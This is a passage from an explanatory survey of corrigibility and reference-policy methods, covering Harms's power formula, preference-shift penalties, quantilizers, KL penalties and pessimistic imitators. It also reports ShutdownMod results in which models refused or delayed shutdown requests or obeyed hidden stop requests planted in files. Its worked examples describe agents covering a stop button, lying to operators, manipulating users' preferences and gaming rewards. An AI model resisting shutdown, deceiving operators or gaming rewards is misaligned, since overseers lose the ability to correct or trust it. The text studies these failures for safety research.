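Empowerment is the principal's expected power under π minus their expected power under π<sub>0</sub>, so an agent that does nothing scores 0. This factor does not measure which values the principal ends up with, so an agent that maximised empowerment alone would completely reshape the principal's values if that made the principal more powerful.

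The similarity term, sim, is meant to prevent this. It compares the probabilities of the principal's possible values under the agent's policy with those under the null policy, and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). One option Harms gives is e<sup>−D</sup>, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Harms multiplies the two factors so that a high score requires both. This also avoids having to decide how much empowerment would justify a given change in values.

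When applied to the operator, the similarity term has the same weakness as the penalty. If V records whether the operator wants this job stopped, D is ln 2 and the similarity is 1/2 for both the warning and the reassurance.

The empowerment term does better. Suppose Q contains two equally likely kinds of operator: a careful one who wants faulty jobs stopped, and a hasty one who wants every job finished. Each values the result they want at 10 and the other at 0. After a warning, the careful operator presses the button and the hasty one doesn't, so each gets the result they want, and power is 10 − 5 = 5. After a false reassurance, neither presses it, and power is 0. If the agent says nothing, the careful operator presses it half the time, and power is 2.5. Empowerment is the change in power relative to saying nothing, so it is 2.5 for the warning and −2.5 for the reassurance.

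Harms's formula can thus distinguish the truth about the fault from a lie, provided that someone has separated the operator's values from their beliefs. It can't make such a distinction when the agent changes what the operator cares about. A conversation that makes the operator careful leaves them as powerful as one that makes them hasty, so only the similarity term can distinguish the two, and both may be equally far from the reference.

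### Objections to the null policy

Harms acknowledged from the start that the similarity term was too crude. It discourages an AI from helping people revise their values in ways they would endorse on reflection, even just by talking about the history of philosophy. If people have already learned something from the AI that changed their values, the term might even lead it to brainwash them into unlearning it, which is the same kind of offsetting as in the vase example.

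A commenter pointed out that the term also stops the AI from defending people against manipulation by others, perhaps even when they ask for help. If a propagandist would have changed the principal's values in the reference world, preventing that change would move the principal away from the reference. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI couldn't even let the principal use general tools it had provided, such as a fortress, to keep such people out. In the extreme case, it might itself manipulate the principal on behalf of whoever would have done so in its absence.

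The same commenter asked what the world would be like if the AI adopted the null policy. Harms had considered the possibility that the principal would switch off the useless AI and build another. If the second AI changed the principal's values, the first would have a reason to make the same changes now. Non-obstruction has a similar problem when people would restart a failed AI.

The commenter thought all this undermined the main attraction of corrigibility, which was that designers were not supposed to need to understand human values. Harms replied that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of those values to avoid disrupting them, but that the designers would not have to supply it beforehand.

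### A freeze that lasts one minute

Harms answered the objections about defence and the state of the world by making the comparison over a shorter period. In this hypothetical, the AI tosses a quantum coin every minute and, with probability 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, takes no action for that minute. The reference is then the values the principal would have if the AI had just frozen, which are roughly their current values.

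An AI with a one-minute freeze as its reference can build the fortress on request. Over the years, the principal's values will move away from those of someone who never had the fortress's protection. But at any given moment, a one-minute freeze would hardly change those values, so the protection doesn't count as influence. People are also unlikely to replace a machine because it paused for a minute. Christiano objects that people would behave strangely in very improbable reference events, but this objection is weaker when the event is so brief.

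The stepwise reference has the same drawback here as in impact penalties, which is that it can miss gradual changes. Suppose the agent gradually changes what the operator cares about, so that the chance of the operator wanting the job stopped falls from 50% to 0 by one percentage point a minute. Compared with a world in which the agent was idle throughout, the similarity at the end is 0.5. A minute-by-minute comparison never gives a similarity below 0.99, because its reference world already includes all the earlier changes.

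Another commenter suggested giving each instruction an approved amount of influence. Someone who asks an AI to teach them philosophy presumably expects to change their mind about something. The AI could consider the ordinary ways of carrying out the instruction and avoid any that would have an unusually large effect on the person's values. It could still use persuasive arguments, but it wouldn't choose its explanations to push the student towards a conclusion.

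Harms liked the idea but worried about how an AI might use its allowance. If a propagandist paid AIs to give their principals certain values, an AI might use the philosophy lesson to earn the money. The commenter agreed that both the amount and the manner of influence have to be ordinary, but wasn't sure that the AI should refuse the propagandist outright, since the principal might welcome the offer. For example, an insurance company might pay someone to stop smoking.

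The principal's present wishes may be a poor guide to how much influence is acceptable, even if using them seems simpler. Harms gives the example of a man who, on Monday, wants to be keen on exercise by Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that acts on what he wants might rearrange them anyway. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should leave his neurons alone and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified.

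Without a formula for manipulation, Harms would train an AI on conservative, uncontroversial examples from a small set of familiar tasks and teach it to be passive everywhere else. Developers could then gradually relax these restrictions.

### The flaw in the power term

In 2024, Harms warned that it would be a grave mistake to make the formula central to training a highly capable AI. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) still included reinforcement learning on a formal measure of corrigibility among five possible training methods. Later in 2025, Harms reported that the formula gives an agent a reason to ruin the world.

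The definition of power is flawed because it subtracts one term from another, so the agent can score just as well by lowering the second term as by raising the first. In the second term, the person's action always matches their true values, since both come from v′. In the first, the action comes from v but the true values are v′, so they usually don't match. An agent that can read people's values can exploit this by obeying when someone's action doesn't match their values and, when it does, making the world as bad as possible by the standards of as many value systems as it can.

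This also works with the two kinds of operator. An agent that warns them and then obeys the button gives them a power of 5. Suppose the agent could also wreck the workshop, which either operator would value at −100, and does so whenever the operator's choice matches their values. In the first term, v and v′ are the same half the time, so the agent wrecks the workshop and the value is −100. The rest of the time it obeys, which gives 10, for an average of −45. The second term is always −100. Power is therefore −45 + 100 = 55, eleven times as much as the obedient agent gives. Real operators nearly always act on their own values, so this agent would nearly always wreck the workshop. The similarity term doesn't prevent this, because wrecking a workshop need not change anyone's values.

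Harms considered dropping the second term. But then an agent given ambiguous instructions by its principal might act on whatever most simple values have in common, such as gaining power, until the ambiguity was resolved. A more complicated repair kept the minus sign and didn't seem to capture the idea of power. Harms discarded the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale, but still regarded corrigibility as a promising target. The other researchers who read the original proposal don't seem to have noticed the problem either.

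### Natural preference shifts

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, are a more concrete example of the same kind of comparison. A system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to make its users' preferences easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares the changes a system causes with "natural preference shifts".

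Ideally, natural preference shifts would be those of a user who could see and process all available content and fully control how their preferences developed. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues instead use the shifts that occur under a recommender that picks content at random. They also use a cruder reference, in which preferences never change.

To measure distance, they take the items a user chose under the system being tested and ask how much the user would have valued them with the reference preferences. Let x<sub>t</sub> be the item chosen at time t, u<sub>t</sub> the user's actual preferences and u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup> the reference preferences. The distance is

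D = Σ<sub>t</sub> E[value of x<sub>t</sub> under u<sub>t</sub> − value of x<sub>t</sub> under u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup>]

D is large if a system has made someone like content that they would otherwise have disliked. In penalised training, the system maximises the sum of the chosen items' values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise immediate engagement, with recommenders that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. The experiments used simulated users because nobody can observe real users' true preferences.

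| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by pushing its users into a narrow range of preferences. By the end, users were choosing things they would have disliked under either set of reference preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, although engagement fell by about 30%. The rise in the total is weaker evidence, since the penalised systems were maximising it.

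A real company wouldn't know how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict this from 7,500 records of past choices. A penalised recommender trained only on users simulated by this model still scored 15.52 with the original simulated users, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The method assumes that the designers know roughly how people choose items given their preferences. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they note that some real systems may not.

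The random recommender also shapes users' preferences, so it is not a neutral reference. The simulated users partly adopt whatever preferences they expect the content to satisfy, so their "natural" preferences are those of people who have been looking at random content. In the experiment, the random feed moved preferences in the opposite direction from the systems that maximised engagement.

### When natural preferences give bad advice

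*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) applies the idea to AI systems in general, with inaction in place of the random recommender. A person's state of mind θ determines the reward function they use to judge what the AI does. The natural evolution of θ is how it would develop if the AI always took the null action. A policy influences the person if, compared with inaction, it changes the probabilities of the different ways θ could develop.

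In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps. If it instead judges every step by the preferences Bob would have had without the AI, it does nothing.

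This natural-shifts objective fails with Derek, who most wants to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. Left to himself, he keeps the ambition but never acts on it. Because his natural preferences favour poetry, the AI pushes him into becoming a poet. He then hates it and rates every step at −10. Scoring an AI by people's uninfluenced preferences doesn't stop it from influencing them, since the uninfluenced person may favour actions that change them. The objective also gives the AI no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have on their own, which is the purpose of a teacher or a therapist.

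Carroll and colleagues tried two stricter rules:

- The AI may not change the natural evolution at all. In most of their examples, this leaves doing nothing as the only acceptable policy.
- Every reward function the person could come to have must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction. This resembles non-obstruction, with a person's possible future selves in place of their possible goals. It allows influence that all of those selves would welcome, but in Bob's case it again permits only inaction.

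Of the eight objectives they compared, every one either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

They also found that the mathematics may not determine whether influence is desirable. A different story with the same states, probabilities and rewards as Bob's case can make the influence seem desirable. The warning and the false reassurance are a smaller example, since they are equally far from silence and differ only in whether the agent's statement is true.

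*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that what an aligned system should do is undetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations, whose values also shift with culture, generations and sudden changes in their environment. An inaction policy would preserve these changes, whether or not anyone approves of them.

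### Planning as though people were out of reach

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, such as the one that sent the ice cream agent the long way round, don't penalise an agent for changing people but have it plan as though it couldn't. The method is meant for "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as someone's political beliefs. If Z is the delicate part and ā a default action, an action a is worth

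E[reward if the agent takes a, but Z develops as it would have after ā]

The designers can estimate Z's natural course by simulating a default policy, assuming that Z stays as it is, or writing a rule for how it usually changes. For plans of more than one step, no experiment can measure this quantity directly, because it combines the effects of two different actions in a single history. The designers therefore have to rely on a simulation or make further assumptions about cause and effect.

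In the stop-button example, Z is whether the operator wants to press the button. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as though the operator will press it with probability 1/2 whatever the agent says, so the warning, the reassurance and silence are all worth 5. The agent gains nothing from lying, which is an improvement on the distance penalty when λ is below 10, but it gains nothing from telling the truth either. If giving the warning took even 0.1 of its effort, the agent would keep quiet about the fault.

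Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective on simulated recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. They treated interests as delicate but allowed the system to influence loyalty. They tried all three ways of estimating the natural course, using random recommendations for the default policy. Each reduced the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy or any noticeable effect on loyalty, and added less than 15% to the training time. The default policy did slightly better than the other two.

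The drift slowed but did not stop. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, which strengthens those interests even if the system has no incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add stability as a third condition for using the method safely. The delicate part of the world is stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no general way to prove stability. User interests in their own simulation were not stable, since even random recommendations changed them.

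## Staying close to random or learned behaviour

A reference policy can be a probability distribution over actions rather than a single course of action, and a model has often learned this distribution from people. The agent then seeks high reward while staying close to the distribution, so that actions people rarely take remain rare. Developers have used this scheme to train large language models, whereas most of the others exist only in theory or in small simulations.

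### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by expected reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal version. If the reference takes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability D(a)/q if it ranks above the cutoff and never takes it if it ranks below. An action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference:

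Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be any harm from action a that the reward leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's guarantee:

Σ<sub>a</sub> Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ<sub>a</sub> D(a) · c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most ten times as much harm on average as the reference, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, as long as the reference does very little of it. According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among the strategies that limit harm in this way. The limit also applies to harm from building an unrestricted subagent, a strategy that defeats some impact penalties. If the reference would almost never build one, the quantilizer will rarely build one.

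Suppose the reference in the stop-button example is a model of human workers, who work openly 98% of the time, cover the button 1% of the time and do nothing 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the best 10% of this behaviour, ranked by expected reward. Covering the button ranks highest and makes up 1 percentage point of that 10%, while working openly makes up the other 9. The quantilizer therefore covers the button 10% of the time. With q = 0.01, it covers the button every time.

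If the reference instead chooses among the three actions with equal probability, covering the button fills the entire best 10%, so the quantilizer with q = 0.1 always covers the button. The guarantee still holds, but it limits the probability of covering the button only to ten times 1/3, which is more than 1 and so rules nothing out. Random behaviour is a poor reference here because it includes too much of what the designers want to avoid, which is much the same reason it was a poor default under the policy counterfactual.

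### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

Taylor's guarantee applies to harms that the reward leaves out. Carey considers the case where the reward also leaves out benefits, and the designers know only that the demonstrations are acceptable on balance. Suppose covering the button does a hidden harm of 98, while working openly has a hidden benefit of 1. The human workers work openly 98% of the time and cover the button 1% of the time, so their hidden benefits and harms cancel out (0.98 × 1 − 0.01 × 98 = 0). The quantilizer covers the button 10% of the time and works openly the other 90%, so its average hidden effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 98 = −8.9.

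Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. If hidden harm is bounded but hidden benefit is not, either imitation or plain maximisation gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer gives a worse one.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game where players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Plain maximisers exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers got better true scores.

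Imitation was harder to beat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed it at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were neural networks trained on a limited number of human games.

### Penalising divergence from the reference

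A more common method is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is under the agent's policy π than under the reference π<sub>0</sub>, and average this over the actions the agent takes:

KL(π‖π<sub>0</sub>) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) · ln(π(a)/π<sub>0</sub>(a))

The divergence, measured in nats, is 0 if the two policies are identical. If the agent always does something that the reference does 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the agent ever does something that the reference never does, the divergence is infinite.

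With U for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty, the agent maximises

Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) · U(a) − β · KL(π‖π<sub>0</sub>)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

π\*(a) = π<sub>0</sub>(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to get U(a) = β · ln(π\*(a)/π<sub>0</sub>(a)) + β · ln Z, and substitute it into what the agent maximises. The result is

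β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on what the agent does. The second is never positive, and is 0 only when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of events instead of single actions.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as updating a belief. The reference is the starting belief about how to behave, the reward is the evidence, and π\* is the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so a language model might give the same answer every time.

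*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, compares the probabilities of two options, a and b:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π<sub>0</sub>(a)/π<sub>0</sub>(b) · exp((U(a) − U(b))/β)

If the two are equally likely under the reference policy, the choice between them depends only on the reward. In the stop-button example, the human workers' odds of covering the button rather than working openly are 1 to 98, and covering it has an expected reward 4 higher. With β = 1, the reward multiplies those odds by e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, and the agent covers the button 36% of the time. With β = 2, it multiplies them by e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, and the agent covers the button 7% of the time.

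| Reference policy | How often it covers the button | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL penalty, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% work openly, 1% do nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% work openly, 1% cover, 1% do nothing | 1% | 10% | 36% | 7% |
| Each action equally likely | 33% | 100% | 98% | 87% |

Because covering the button has the highest reward, neither method can make it less likely than it is under the reference. A quantilizer at least limits the increase to a factor of 1/q, however large the reward, but a KL penalty has no such limit. If covering the button had a reward of 14 instead of 9, the KL-penalized agent with β = 2 would cover it 48% of the time, while the quantilizer would still cover it 10% of the time.

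Both methods therefore assume that the people or model behind the reference accept correction, that the agent's copy of their behaviour is accurate where it matters, and that small departures from the reference don't accumulate.

### Reference models in training

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which is trained on people's judgements of which answers are better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual reference as the same language model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). A model that maximised the score alone might exploit errors in the reward model, so developers apply the KL penalty to each token, or fragment of text.

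Recent training recipes omit the penalty for tasks such as mathematics, where a simple rule can check the answer, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. Other recipes keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current version of the model.

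These resets weaken the penalty. One round of training multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(U/β). If the result becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies them by exp(U/β) again, so k rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty weight of β/k. With β = 2 and the human workers' behaviour as the first reference, the agent covers the button 7% of the time after one round, 36% after two and 97% after four. Each round moves it at most half a nat from its current reference. A one-minute freeze can miss gradual changes in a person's values in the same way.

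Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can nevertheless make the reward model more accurate on the language model's answers, because they steer training away from narrow peaks in the reward, which often come from errors. They got better results by directly penalising how steeply the expected reward changes as the language model changes. That method needs no reference policy, but they have not shown that it avoids broad regions where the reward is wrong.

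Keeping the original reference doesn't solve the problem if the unwanted behaviour is already in it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with an automatic checker that accepts all correct answers but also some wrong ones. Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, so by the formula for π\*, a KL penalty leaves their ratio on any given question as it was under the reference.

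Moya and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of answer and only one kind is correct. The record would look the same if the other kind were correct instead, so a correction that helps in one case does damage in the other. They propose having someone audit a sample of the accepted answers. In their experiments, this reduced errors and increased correct answers. The equivalent for the stop button would be to have someone inspect finished jobs and record whether the agent had covered the button.

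### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

Training a model to imitate people ensures that it gives a reasonable probability to what they do, but is less effective at ruling out what they would never do. Suppose the workers never cover the button, but the model of them covers it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the model exactly. The workers' divergence from the model is about 0.01 nats, and the agent's is 0. But the agent's divergence from the workers is infinite, because the agent sometimes covers the button and they never do.

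*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the gap can become much more serious when something new happens. The paper analyses an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every program that might describe how people act, giving more weight to programs that are short and fit the data.

Any program that fits the data well has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on does whatever earns the agent the most reward. For example, one program might describe workers who never cover the button, and its twin might describe workers who don't cover it until the workshop first floods. If the workshop has never flooded, both programs fit the data equally well. The twin's only disadvantage is that it takes longer to describe.

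If the extra description takes 10 bits, such twins together keep at least 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1/1,024, of the imitator's total weight. Once the workshop floods, the agent can follow the twin's policy from then on with a total divergence of at most ln 1,024, or about 6.9 nats. The real workers might never behave this way in a flood, but the imitator has no data that could rule it out.

More data hardly helps, because the agent only needs a new event that is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, over time, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

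They don't think replacing KL divergence with another measure would solve the problem. Total variation distance, which is based on the differences between probabilities rather than their ratios, does worse. Even if the reference perfectly copies trustworthy people, the only actions that become more likely under a limit on this distance are those that maximise the flawed reward. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability.

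### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was then close to the state of the art. They used it as the reference for an agent that played a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral also wrote the student's replies, and the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each reply, depending on how positive another model rated it. Each agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

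The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing so that more replies would fit. They used much of their budget at the start to establish these patterns, which then took little divergence to maintain. The agents with 10 nats did not have enough budget to change the spacing, and they moved towards silence with only moderate success.

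When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the resulting conversations, it chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3%.

A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does in only one in e<sup>10</sup> (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing in as many as one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data. The agent's behaviour was therefore probably further from that of real people than from Mixtral's.

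In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies was about the same for the 10-nat agents and higher for the 20-nat agents, even though average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on total divergence, not divergence per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The proof also requires a policy that is simple because it maximises the reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. Finally, the outcome was bad but not catastrophic.

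### Imitators and agents that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible programs and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

Suppose the pessimistic imitator keeps two programs for what workers do after a flood. In one, they always work openly, and in the other, they work openly half the time and cover the button half the time. The imitator works openly with probability 1/2, never covers the button, and asks for help the rest of the time. An ordinary imitator that assigned the two programs equal probability would cover the button 25% of the time.

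If the set includes the correct program, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real people do. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. The designers can choose a set large enough that it very likely always includes the correct program.

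The probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time, but the agent may still need a person at any moment. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour may keep an agent from reaching its full potential. The greatest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Using several models in place of the full set might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

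An earlier design, from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), applies pessimism to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its beliefs about people. The agent considers only its most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. A mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, can choose an action for the agent. The agent asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent's own worst-case estimate, or when that estimate is zero.

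Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before, for any event within a chosen limit of computational complexity. The designers don't have to describe the event or even be able to recognise it.

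The proof relies on the same kind of twin that undermines the Bayesian imitator. For any event that has never happened, some model of the world matches reality until the event occurs and predicts no reward afterwards, and the data can't rule it out. A Bayesian imitator gives its untested twins some weight, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit. A pessimistic agent instead plans for the worst case, so it avoids the event.

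A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cover the stop button if the mentor never does. This guarantee no longer applies once the mentor has covered the button even once, perhaps to keep the rain off, because the event then has a precedent. If the agent saw that covering the button earned a reward of 9, it has a reason to do the same. The mentor would also need to let the agent experience some button presses, since an agent that avoids everything new may try to avoid the first press.

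The agent also does not copy how often its mentor takes each action. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Like the Bayesian imitator, this agent is impractical to compute except in very simple settings.

### Small deviations that add up

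A quantilizer's limit of 1/q applies to each choice it makes. Suppose that disabling a stop button takes three steps, and the reference takes each independently with probability 1%. It then disables the button once in a million attempts. If these steps rank highest, an agent that applies a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to each step takes each with probability 10%, so it disables the button once in a thousand attempts, a thousand times as often as the reference. An agent that applies the quantilizer once to complete plans can disable the button at most ten times as often as the reference, or once in 100,000 attempts. But it needs a reference distribution over complete plans, which is much harder to learn. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

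A KL penalty on each action can miss gradual drift too. For example, the button might have a sliding cover that the machine's vibrations move one notch at each step, towards the button or away from it. Under the reference policy, both directions are equally likely. An agent that moves the cover towards the button 60% of the time diverges from the reference by only 0.02 nats per step, but after 100 steps the cover is on average 20 notches closer.

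Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest comparing the situations that the agent's policy and the reference policy lead to, as well as the actions they take. They use the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with less weight on the distant future. In their main example, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The true goal is the patient's health, but the agent's reward gives priority to saving money on insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

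Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the flawed reward has a correlation of r with the true one in the situations that the reference policy visits. They measure the distance between the two occupancy measures with the χ² divergence, which penalises situations that are rare under the reference more heavily than KL divergence does. If gains are relative to the reference and in standard deviations, then

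true gain ≥ (1/r) · (gain in flawed reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

For example, if r = 0.8 and the flawed reward rises by one standard deviation, a χ² divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the agent may have made things worse. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure based on actions alone can provide such a guarantee.

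They also trained agents in simulations of traffic control, pandemic lockdown policy, and insulin treatment. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
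| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalising actions prevented the worst results, but did only about as well as the reference in the pandemic and insulin simulations. Penalising states and actions improved on the reference in all three simulations. These results use the best penalty weight, which is easier to find in a simulation where the true reward is available.

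The two methods are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because nothing it does affects what it sees next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when language models work as agents over many steps, as many now do. Comparing states would detect the sliding cover, provided that the button is rarely covered under the reference policy.

### Whether current models accept correction

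A language model is a convenient reference policy for training another agent, but how that model responds to correction then matters. The ShutdownMod tests by Biyani and colleagues measured this. When the request to stop arrived partway through a recorded software task, the model could stop, delay, refuse or check the signature. Continuing to work, delaying and refusing all counted as non-compliance.

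They tested the seven models on 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They tried six versions of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures. In another set, they hid an unauthorised request to stop in a file or query result that the model read, and counted stopping as a mistake.

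| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
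| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first four columns of figures give the rate of non-compliance. These rates are low for a finished product, but an agent that uses one of these models as its reference can multiply them. If ignoring a request earned the most reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could ignore 39% of requests on Terminal-Bench with Kimi K3 as its reference, all of them with Qwen, and 3% with GPT-5.6-Sol.

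An average can also hide the situations where a model is least reliable. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its overall non-compliance rate. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a task to 6.1% near the end.

Some of the non-compliance came from doubts about whether the request was genuine. This was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench, at 38.6% of cases, mostly from Qwen, which seldom checked the signature. But on SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Choosing the model that stops most readily isn't a solution either, since Gemini also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests.

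ShutdownMod does not test everything a reference policy would need. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent which manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. So would an agent that covered the stop button, so the figures can't show how often these models would do that. The tests also involve only goals given in the models' instructions, not goals the models might have acquired in training. Other models could usually tell that the tests were evaluations, so the tested models may have noticed too and behaved better than they otherwise would.

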